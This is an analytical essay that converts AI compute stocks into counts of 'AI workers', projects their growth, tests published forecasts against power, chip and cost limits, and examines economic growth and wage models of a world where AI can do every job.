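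With ranges this wide, the average is also a poor summary. In the independent case, the median is 200 million, but the average is about 650 million because a few very large values pull it up. When three tenfold uncertainties are multiplied together, the average is about 19 times the median. Forecasters who run simulations should therefore report the median and the range, and make clear which figure they are quoting.

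### Differences between countries

A world average hides unequal access to AI computing power, most of which is in one country. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The table applies these shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Place | H100-equivalents | People per H100-equivalent |
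|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 24 |
| China | 2 million | 700 |
| Rest of the world | 3.6 million | 1,800 |
| World | 20 million | 410 |

The United States has about 75 times as much AI computing power per person as the rest of the world outside China. The gap is probably widening, since *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the US share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78%. Epoch AI based these figures mainly on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. This is nearly double its share of computing power, because many of its chips are slower models.

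The World Bank finds even larger gaps between rich and poor countries. In 2024, the United States had about 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. Most of these servers handle ordinary web traffic, so the ratios reflect differences in digital infrastructure and should not be used to count AI workers. High-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers in June 2025, but 77% of the capacity of shared commercial data centres. The World Bank warns that such figures are only indicative, because companies and governments keep much of the data secret.

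These figures show where the machines are, but people elsewhere can use their output over the internet. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Those exports were worth $8.3 billion in 2023, equal to only 4% of the revenue of the three largest cloud companies. Trade statistics may miss sales through foreign subsidiaries, so the true share of foreign use could be much higher. Either way, trade does little to help the poorest countries. About 84% of US cloud exports went to other high-income countries, 2% to lower-middle-income countries and almost none to low-income ones.

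A national estimate can change considerably depending on whether it counts the chips located in a country or the AI used there. If the United States used all the output of the chips on its territory, it would have 72% of the 91 million AI workers, or 65 million, equal to 48% of its full-time workforce. If countries used AI in proportion to their GDP, the US share would be 27%, or 25 million AI workers, equal to 18% of its full-time workforce. GDP is only a stand-in for use, because good data on AI use by country are scarce, but a forecaster interested in American jobs should start from an estimate of use.

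Epoch AI attributes 71% of computing power to five US companies. That is almost the same as the share located in the United States, but these companies also own data centres abroad. Ownership helps to show who earns the profits, while location determines which government can tax or regulate the data centres. Neither shows who receives the work that AI does. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but 0.3% of its GDP, so even if they used AI in proportion to their GDP, they would have about 270,000 AI workers for some 740 million people.

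## Projecting the ratio forward

The number of AI workers can grow because the world adds computing power, because each unit of computing power produces more tokens, or because better software needs less computing to do the same work. The three growth rates multiply:

Growth in AI workers = growth in H100-equivalents × growth in tokens per H100-equivalent × growth in software efficiency

The second rate holds the model fixed, so smaller models and shorter answers count only toward the third. The number of H100-equivalents already reflects the speed of newer chips, so multiplying its growth by a separate allowance for faster chips would count that speed twice. Population growth is slow enough to ignore.

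### Hardware and output per chip

Epoch AI finds that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure includes an unusual surge in 2023, when the computing power that chip makers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Since 2024, these quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If they keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will slow to about the same rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

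Individual companies can grow faster than this for a while. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip industry.

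Estimates of output per chip disagree. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size, with prompts of fixed length, grows 3.4-fold a year. The chips' combined arithmetic speed grows at the same rate, and it limits capacity in the long run because their combined memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year. On this estimate, tokens per H100-equivalent hardly change. In Li's more recent comparison for Epoch AI, capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, which implies that each H100-equivalent could produce about 1.8 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Li's index gives weight to memory, which matters more for agents' long prompts, but it covers only one year, so 4.6 is a less reliable rate to project than 3.4.

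### The claim of 25-fold growth

Better software efficiency can make the number of AI workers grow much faster than the hardware. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year, with computing power for inference growing 2.5-fold and efficiency improving tenfold.

The figure of 2.5 comes mainly from Nvidia's installed computing power, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse rounded this up after a second calculation, based on AI companies' revenue. That revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before, so even twofold revenue growth implied that computing power was growing 2 × 1.35 = 2.7-fold a year. The first calculation assumes that inference keeps a constant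 share of computing power, and the second assumes that AI companies charge a fixed margin over the cost of renting hardware.

The tenfold figure comes from the fall in token prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a model that scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. By early 2025, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% and cost about $0.04 per million tokens. The price fell 500-fold, which is about 15-fold a year over the 2.3 years between the two prices, or eightfold a year if spread over three years.

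MacAskill and Moorhouse also draw support from the growth of effective training compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms. They estimate that it grows more than tenfold a year and that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. However, one of their calculations for this rule implies a smaller saving. If developers increase a model's size and its training data together, halving the running cost requires quadrupling effective training compute. A tenfold increase would then cut the running cost only 3.2-fold (√10).

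Multiplying 2.5 by 10 also counts some hardware progress twice. Token prices fall partly because chips deliver more computing per dollar, and growth in computing power already includes those better chips. Dividing 25 by the 1.35-fold annual hardware improvement gives about 18.5. Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits, which does not increase the work a chip can do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold annual growth conservative, because developers can also use better software to make AI workers more capable instead of more numerous. Including improvements made after the main training run would raise the rate to 75-fold. But they expect limits on power and chip production to slow growth to an average of just over tenfold a year over the next decade, unless AI itself speeds up software research. Their statement that AI labour grows more than 500 times faster than human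 research labour compares growth rates (2,400% a year against less than 5%), not amounts of labour.

### Years until AI workers match the labour force

At one brain per H100, the chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to 20 million AI workers. To match the 3.5 billion people in work, that number would have to grow 175-fold:

Years to match = ln(175) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

The table also shows how long it would take starting from the previous section's estimate of 91 million full-time workers, which would have to grow only 38-fold.

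| Annual growth | Basis | Years from 20 million | Years from 91 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Nvidia's installed computing power since 2019 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 3.4-fold | Inference capacity at fixed model size | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents, latest year | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 7.5-fold | Hardware 2.5, software 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 25-fold | Hardware 2.5, software 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Starting from the end of 2025, the number of AI workers would reach 3.5 billion, the size of the human labour force, in early 2032 at the slowest growth rate (2.3-fold a year) and in the summer of 2027 at the fastest (25-fold a year). Growth this fast makes the starting number less important. If that number is ten times too high, the true date is 2.8 years later at the slowest rate but only 0.7 years later at the fastest. Even at 3.5 billion, AI workers would match the human labour force only on the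 tasks that AI can do.

### Does software efficiency improve tenfold a year?

Most of the difference between the slow and fast dates comes from software, and published estimates of its progress vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls all came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

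In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better software on prices from the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They looked at open models, which any company can run, and took the lowest price any provider charged for each. Competition should keep that price close to the cost of running the model. They also used prices from about the same date for old and new models, so that all of them ran on current hardware.

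Their results depend on the method. When they grouped models by benchmark score and followed the cheapest in each group, prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. When they included all models and adjusted for scores statistically, prices fell only 3- to 4-fold. They settled on a range of 3- to 10-fold. Input token prices fell almost twice as fast as output token prices, so an average of the two overstates progress when workers are counted by output tokens.

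Even a perfect measurement of this kind would describe only the cost of an ability that AI already has. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year but suggests that benchmarks exaggerate the fall. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the output of larger ones. These models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model can work well as a general agent.

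Harder tasks also use more computing. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts a text question at about 0.1 to 0.6 watt-hours and a task involving reasoning or an agent at several to tens of watt-hours. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* attributes the rise to the shift from chatbots to reasoning models, which write more tokens per task, and then to agents, which break one request into many calls to the model. The newest models continue the pattern. GPT-6 Astra, for example, costs six times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on the long computing tasks described earlier.

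In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mytton cites a 75% cost reduction for DeepSeek V4. Abilities that only the most expensive models have today may therefore be much cheaper within a year or so.

The right rate for a forecast depends on whether the work stays the same. For tasks that AI already does well, such as sorting customer emails, a forecaster can apply the full three- to tenfold improvement. If the forecast has AI taking on harder jobs each year, the forecaster must divide that improvement by the growth in computing the work requires. Suppose the computing needed for a fixed ability falls fivefold a year, but the work given to AI gets harder, so that a day of it would take three times as much computing as the year before if efficiency had not changed. The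 net gain is 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7, and with 2.5-fold hardware growth the number of AI workers rises about fourfold a year instead of 12.5-fold.

### Growth in use

Token use is growing about tenfold a year, at Google and across all providers, according to Epoch AI. This is a poor measure of growth in AI labour, because it mixes large and small models and includes Google's automatic search summaries. Token use also cannot keep growing faster than capacity for long. At the end of 2025, Blackwell racks could generate about 36 times as many tokens with short prompts as people were receiving. If use grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, that margin disappears in about 3.3 years. The real margin is probably smaller, since many popular models are larger than Kimi K2.6 and some of the chips are used for training. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that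 chips were already scarce.

When capacity runs out, prices rise or users move to smaller models. Growth in total use must then slow to the rate at which hardware and software together add capacity. A forecaster who projects the tenfold rate further assumes that efficiency will improve fast enough to sustain it.

Growth within a single company can be even more misleading. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would rise 4,096-fold in a year, taking the median researcher from $600 a day in August 2026 to about $2.5 million a day the following August. The doubling rate reflects how quickly one group adopted a new tool and has little bearing on how many AI workers the world can run.

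### Testing a forecast from 2025

In 2025, caseymilkweed forecast that the world would have enough computing power to match 1% of knowledge workers that year, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The forecast starts from the 8 million AI workers described earlier and assumes the cost of inference falls tenfold a year. It leaves out growth in the number of chips, although caseymilkweed notes that the number was doubling every year.

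The figure for 2026 has held up, mainly because of those missing chips. The data centre figures in the previous section imply that the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At caseymilkweed's rate of two workers each, they could do the work of 88 million people, or about 9% of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers, without any improvement in software. Part of the increase comes from a wider count, because caseymilkweed's estimate of 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 covered only Nvidia. Epoch AI's finding that the world stock tripled in 2025 implies nearly 7 million at that date.

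The forecast for 2027 depends more on software. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year from July 2026, the same conversion gives about 35% of knowledge workers by the end of 2027. To reach 100%, software would have to become about three times as efficient over those eighteen months, a slower rate of improvement than the lowest that Gundlach and colleagues found.

But caseymilkweed's forecast is about capacity, which is much larger than actual use. By the previous section's estimate, people were receiving AI output equal to the work of about 6 million people, or 0.6% of knowledge workers. Even if AI matches the computing power of all knowledge workers by 2027, it could still be doing only a small fraction of their work.

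### A million fast copies

AI 2027 applies the projection to a single company. Its April 2025 compute forecast projects that the leading AI company will use 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a world total of 100 million. The company would use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. According to the forecast's summary, this is enough for about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

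The forecast's detailed table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027. The summary equates 500 words per second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a human thinks at 10 words per second. At three quarters of a word per token, each copy would think at about 320 words per second, or 32 times human speed. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as about 19 million people, compared with 50 million in the summary.

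Running each copy faster reduces the number of copies that the same chips can run. AI 2027 calculates that 1,000 of the specialised inference chips it expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440 and total output by a factor of 15, because smaller batches share each loading of the model among fewer users. Multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed therefore gives a total that the chips could not produce.

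These totals also assume that one AI token is worth as much as the same amount of human thought. The table's 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day. At 8 million tokens per workday, the upper end of Epoch AI's timed tasks, the copies would do the work of 2.8 million people, though a much better model might need far fewer tokens.

Hardware has so far kept up with AI 2027, which forecast 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The world seems to have passed 40 million by July 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of Blackwell chips would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, close to AI 2027's 15 million. The software assumptions are bolder. In AI 2027, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while its ability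 rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. AI 2027 attributes this to AI speeding up its own development.

### Converting workers back into electricity, chips and money

To check whether a projection of billions of AI workers is possible, we can calculate how many chips it implies and how much electricity and money those chips would require. AI 2027 projects that each H100-equivalent added in 2027 will need 550 watts, including its share of the data centre, and cost $15,000. The power figure is a reasonable reduction from recent hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that those 15 million H100-equivalents require over 10 gigawatts, which works out to at least 670 watts each.

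The table shows what 3.5 billion workers would require, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents and 20 million workers.

| | Hardware growth only | Hardware 2.5-fold, software 3-fold | Hardware 2.5-fold, software 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per H100-equivalent | 1 | 17 | 40 |
| H100-equivalents | 3.5 billion | 209 million | 87 million |
| Electricity | 1,900 GW | 115 GW | 48 GW |
| Cost of the chips and data centres | $52 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

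The first column fails the check. It would use more than half of the electricity the world now uses, which averages about 3,700 gigawatts, and cost about half of a year's world GDP. Making the chips would take 58 years at the rate AI 2027 forecasts for 2027, which is 60 million H100-equivalents a year. Growth of 3.4-fold a year would require all of this by early 2030. Chips will be more efficient by then, but even if they used a third of the power, they would need over 600 gigawatts in total. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects American AI data centres to need about 100 gigawatts in 2030 if current trends continue.

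The 25-fold projection, by contrast, passes easily. Its 87 million H100-equivalents would draw less than the roughly 60 gigawatts that AI 2027 forecasts for AI worldwide at the end of 2027. The middle column would need 115 gigawatts by mid-2028, somewhat more than AI 2027's figure would reach by then if it doubled every year. The fastest projection looks the most feasible because most of its growth comes from software, which this check does not cover. A forecaster who accepts it has to justify a 40-fold gain in efficiency in about a year and a half.

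Electricity is unlikely to be the first limit on hardware. Data centres' power needs are doubling every year, according to Ostrovsky, and AI 2027 assumes that chips do 1.26 times as much computing per watt each year. Together these imply that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches the recent trend in chip sales. Ostrovsky expects electricity supply in the United States to keep up, because electricity costs little compared with the chips and companies can build gas turbines quickly.

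Money is a tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI, AI companies and their suppliers were on course to invest about $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world GDP. The largest cloud companies' investment has grown by about 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates support about 2.2-fold annual growth in new computing power (1.7 × 1.3). To sustain 3.4-fold growth, spending would have to rise 2.6-fold a year, reaching about $18 trillion in 2029, roughly a sixth of today's world GDP. If spending grew by 70% a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2029.

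Even the lower path needs outside finance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A case study of Anthropic listed on the same page found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Investors may keep funding the spending as long as AI revenue grows quickly, but spending of $18 trillion would be possible only if AI had already made the world economy much larger.

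Limits on chip production could slow growth further. AI 2027 projects that the number of chips, adjusted for their size, will grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by the supply of fast memory and the equipment that joins it to processors. After that, AI chips would take up so much of the most advanced production lines that growth would fall to around 1.25-fold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.7-fold a year afterwards, hardware alone would not provide one H100-equivalent for every worker until about 2034.

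## From AI workers to growth if AI can do every job

Suppose AI could do every job that people do. To work out how much a given number of AI workers would then add to the economy, economists can use a production function, a formula that relates output to the labour and capital behind it:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output per year, L is the number of workers, and K is the value of machines, buildings and other capital. A is productivity, or how much output an economy gets from its workers and capital. The exponent α sets how strongly output depends on labour, and in a competitive economy it equals labour's share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu use an α of 0.7.

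AI workers that can replace people in any job add to L. The table shows how output changes when they join the world's 3.5 billion human workers and everything else stays the same.

| AI workers added | Increase in workforce | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI) | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 91 million (the worked estimate for the end of 2025) | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 350 million | 10% | 6.9% |
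| 3.5 billion | 100% | 62% |

Doubling the workforce raises output by only 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62) because each worker then has half as much equipment. If capital doubled too, output would double. With an α of 0.6, doubling the workforce alone would raise output by 52%.

With world GDP at $100 trillion, 7 million AI workers would add about $140 billion a year and 91 million would add about $1.8 trillion. These estimates assume that AI workers are as useful in a hospital or on a building site as at writing software, which is not true of current AI.

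### One-time gains and lasting growth

The 62% is a one-time rise in output, which economists call a level effect. If the workforce doubled in one year and then stopped growing, output would rise by 62% and growth would then return to normal. If the same doubling took ten years, it would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth.

A lasting increase in the growth rate requires the workforce to keep expanding. To raise output by 30% every year without more capital or better technology, the total number of workers, human and AI, would have to grow by about 45% a year.

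The number of AI workers can grow quickly for years before they have that effect. The table starts with 91 million at the end of 2025 and multiplies that number by 2.5 each year, in line with recent hardware growth. It holds everything else fixed.

| Year | AI workers at the end of the year | Growth in total workforce | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 228 million | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 2027 | 569 million | 9.2% | 6.3% |
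| 2028 | 1.4 billion | 21% | 14% |
| 2029 | 3.6 billion | 43% | 29% |
| 2030 | 8.9 billion | 76% | 48% |

Output growth approaches 30% only when there are about as many AI workers as human ones. Without better software, the last row would require almost 2 billion H100-equivalents, and money and chip production would probably run short before then. But growth would be faster than in the table if investors also built more factories and machines.

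### When savings can buy workers

In today's economy, investors can buy more machines but not more people to run them. Each additional machine therefore adds less output than the one before, and investment alone cannot sustain growth. If AI could do every job, investors could also buy AI workers.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in 2001. In the model that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes, computers replace people once they are cheap enough, and growth then depends mainly on how fast computer prices fall. World output grows 4.3% a year without machine intelligence. With it, and with computer prices halving every two years (a continuous fall of 34.7% a year), the growth rate is:

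(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45%

The 1% is general technological progress, and the 0.27 is the combined weight of labour and computers in production. The 0.23 is 1 minus that weight and the 0.5 for other capital. AI chips have not become cheaper quite that fast. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years. At that rate, Hanson's formula gives 37%.

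Davidson (2021) reached a similar conclusion from history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and produced still more output, so growth sped up. Around 1880, people began to have fewer children as they became richer, which broke this loop. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% a year. AI workers could restore the loop, because more output would again pay for more workers.

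Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. In the most thorough expert survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers must be for this loop to produce 30% growth, even with no technological progress. Let s be the savings rate, meaning the share of output that people invest, and let c be the cost of the hardware that runs one AI worker. The derivation ignores wear and tear:

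- Investors spend a fraction f of their savings on AI workers and the rest on other capital. Each year they add s × f × Y ÷ c workers and s × (1 − f) × Y of capital.
- In steady growth, workers and capital increase at the same rate. Growth is fastest when f equals α, so 70% of investment goes to AI workers.
- The growth rate is then s × A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) ÷ c^α. With α at 0.7, this is about 0.54 × A × s ÷ c^0.7.
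- To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu used the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. This gives an A of about 2,337 and a growth rate of 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7.
- Setting the growth rate to at least 0.3 and solving for c gives the condition:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000 per worker, because 0.2^(10/7) is about 0.1. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the cost per worker is also $15,000, using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and 2023 hardware prices. A savings rate of about 20% would therefore be just enough for explosive growth. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and some East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

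This leaves almost no margin for error. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, an AI worker costs $150,000. The condition then holds only if people save everything they earn. At a savings rate of 20%, the economy would grow by 6% a year.

The $15,000 figure needs correcting. The condition requires the purchase price of the hardware for one worker, but Erdil and Besiroglu spread the cost of an H100 and its electricity over three years, which gives the annual cost of running a worker. They also used the H100's higher advertised speed, which is double the ordinary one. At the ordinary speed and their utilisation of 40%, a $30,000 H100 matches 0.8 brains, so the hardware for one worker costs $37,500 and the required savings rate rises to 38%.

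Working hours have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu count one worker per brain, but hardware that runs day and night could do the work of up to 4.2 full-time employees. That would reduce the cost per worker to about $8,900 and the required savings rate to 14%.

### The condition at current prices

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $25,600 on average in 2025 and that each Blackwell chip in a GB200 system costs $33,000 to $42,000. The Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, so it costs about $15,000 per H100-equivalent.

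The cost of compute includes the rest of the data centre as well as the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. One gigawatt can run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the total cost is about $37,000 per H100-equivalent.

The table keeps the earlier rule of one brain per H100-equivalent. The last two columns show the savings rate needed for 30% growth.

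| Hardware | Cost per brain | One worker per brain | 4.2 workers per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only | $25,600 | 29% | 11% |
| GB200, chip only | $14,900 | 20% | 7% |
| GB200, including the data centre | $36,700 | 37% | 14% |

The last row comes closest to the real cost. Ordinary savings rates would be enough if AI workers can do useful work 24 hours a day. If they can work only when people do, the required rate is close to the 40% that some East Asian countries have reached. Inflation makes the condition slightly easier to meet than the table shows, because the $150,000 is in 2017 dollars.

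The estimate of the brain's compute still matters far more than the price of chips. If the brain's compute is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, every savings rate in the table is five times higher. In the last row, people would have to save 187% of output, which is impossible, or 68% if AI works around the clock.

Falling costs could solve this problem. At the current rate, hardware alone would take about eight years to become ten times cheaper. Software may improve faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But those benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and nobody can yet measure how fast costs fall for AI that can do every job.

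### Costs and delays that the condition leaves out

Chips wear out or become obsolete. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely for Nvidia's chips. If the economy loses a quarter of its AI workers and 5% of its other capital each year, growth falls by 19 percentage points (0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5%). Investment then has to support 49% growth before these losses to achieve 30% after them. This raises the savings rates in the last row of the table from 37% to 61%, and from 14% to 22%.

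Many jobs also require a body. Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial robot of the kind used for spot welding costs around $100,000, though mass production could make robots much cheaper. If half of all AI workers needed a robot at that price, the average cost per brain would rise from $36,700 to $86,700. Even without wear and tear, the required savings rate would be 68%, or 25% if the robots also worked around the clock.

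New capacity takes time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that this delay slows growth noticeably, though they describe the effect as minor. If savings typically take a year to become working capacity, growth that would otherwise be 30% falls to 24%. With a two-year delay, it falls to 21%.

The least realistic assumption is that chip prices stay the same however many chips investors buy. If Americans saved 20% of a $20 trillion economy and spent it all on AI workers at $15,000 each, they would buy 267 million in the first year. If each worker runs on one H100-equivalent, that would take 13 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Demand on that scale would push chip prices up until chip makers could build many more factories.

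The economy would also have to change what it invests in. Under the formula, a savings rate of 20% means investing 14% of output in AI workers every year. In 2026, AI companies and their suppliers were on course to invest less than 1% of world GDP.

### When computing power does most of the work

Erdil and Besiroglu multiply labour by capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows that if AI can do every job and computing power keeps growing, output eventually becomes a sum:

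Output = A × (AI compute + human labour measured in compute)

Here A is the output that each unit of compute adds. Restrepo measures workers by the compute AI would need to do the most demanding work they can do. Suppose replacing an accountant takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. While the accountant keeps working, that compute is free for other work, so the accountant adds as much to output as another 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of chips.

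The sum is valid only when the economy has enough compute to do some of every kind of work that growth depends on. People may still do other work. Restrepo counts the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work as part of compute, so doubling compute can eventually double output, whereas doubling the workforce in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula raises output by only 62% unless capital grows too.

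In the long run, output therefore grows as fast as compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, output would too, even before counting any feedback through research. Wages cannot grow that fast, because no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job.

This cap on wages also limits the labour share:

Labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (AI compute + human compute)

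If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the world's population has about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s of computing power. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 deliver about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 50% utilisation. The formula then gives an upper limit of 99.8% on the labour share. The actual share is nearer 60%, so this limit does not meaningfully constrain it today.

The table shows how much AI compute is needed to lower the limit and when the world would have that much. The last column assumes that limits on chip production slow growth after 2027.

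| Highest possible labour share | AI compute needed (FLOP/s) | Year, at 2.5-fold growth | Year, if growth slows to 1.7-fold after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2032 | 2035 |
| 10% | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2034 | 2040 |
| 1% | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2037 | 2044 |

These dates assume that the necessary software exists by then. They also depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power, for which Restrepo considers values of up to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that value, even 2.5-fold annual growth would take until about 2040 to bring the limit down to 50%. Restrepo's chapter describes the economy's long-run state but does not forecast when the economy will reach it. It cites an estimate that the world could one day have 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s, at which point almost none of the income would go to human labour.

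### How wages would reach the cap

EconoTimes reported a transaction price of $2.74 for an hour on an H100 in October 2026. At that price, the wage cap would be $2.74 an hour for any job that AI could do with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But if software that could do every job appeared tomorrow, wages would not immediately fall to that level. The world's chips could run only about 20 million brains, so employers would at first bid up the price of an hour on a chip towards workers' wages.

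Restrepo distinguishes two paths to the long-run outcome. If computing power is the scarce resource, employers automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If software is the constraint, wages can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that had required a particular skill. With AI compute at about 1/400 of human compute, the gradual path looks more likely if the software arrives soon. The later it arrives, the more chips will already be available to run it, and the more sudden the change could be.

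### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the assumption that doubling compute and labour doubles output. Scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could still limit growth unless AI can find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the physical limits are distant. People use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun, so even if every AI worker used as much energy as a person does today, there would be room for 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers. This is a good argument that physical limits will not stop growth early, but it does not show that mines and power stations can expand by 30% a year.

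Thompson and colleagues point out that people also shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they become richer. People may want only a limited amount of some goods, and value others mainly because few people have them. Twice as much compute might then produce twice as many goods without making people twice as well off.

The disagreement about wages is sharper. Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after the transition as before AI, because they could always form a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. Thompson and colleagues reply that wages should be compared with those in today's partly automated economy, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

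The dispute also depends on how quickly buildings, energy and equipment can catch up with the number of AI workers. In the production function, if AI doubles the workforce while capital stays fixed, each worker's wage falls by 19%, but wages return to where they started if capital doubles too. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument for higher wages can fail when AI and people compete for other scarce resources, although AI may also help expand the supply of those resources.

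Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes growth in computing power for granted. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have avoided such a slowdown so far, but Epoch AI believes that developers have already made most of the easy gains from using less precise numbers. If chips stopped getting cheaper, spending would have to grow as fast as compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition partly addresses this objection, because the number of AI workers in their model depends on how many the economy can afford.

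Even when AI can do a job, people may remain cheaper for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Total output and output per person

Unlike additional people, AI workers do not buy food or houses. If they double output, people have to consume twice as much each or invest the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that raising consumption per person could be harder than supplying a larger population, because it may require better goods and services, not just more of them. They expect explosive growth to be significantly more difficult if AI cannot speed up research.

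They also give a reason to think that consumption per person could rise a long way without new technology. In most countries, GDP would be many times higher if everyone lived as well as the richest residents. The goods and services this would take already exist, and the difficulty would be finding enough resources to provide them to everyone.

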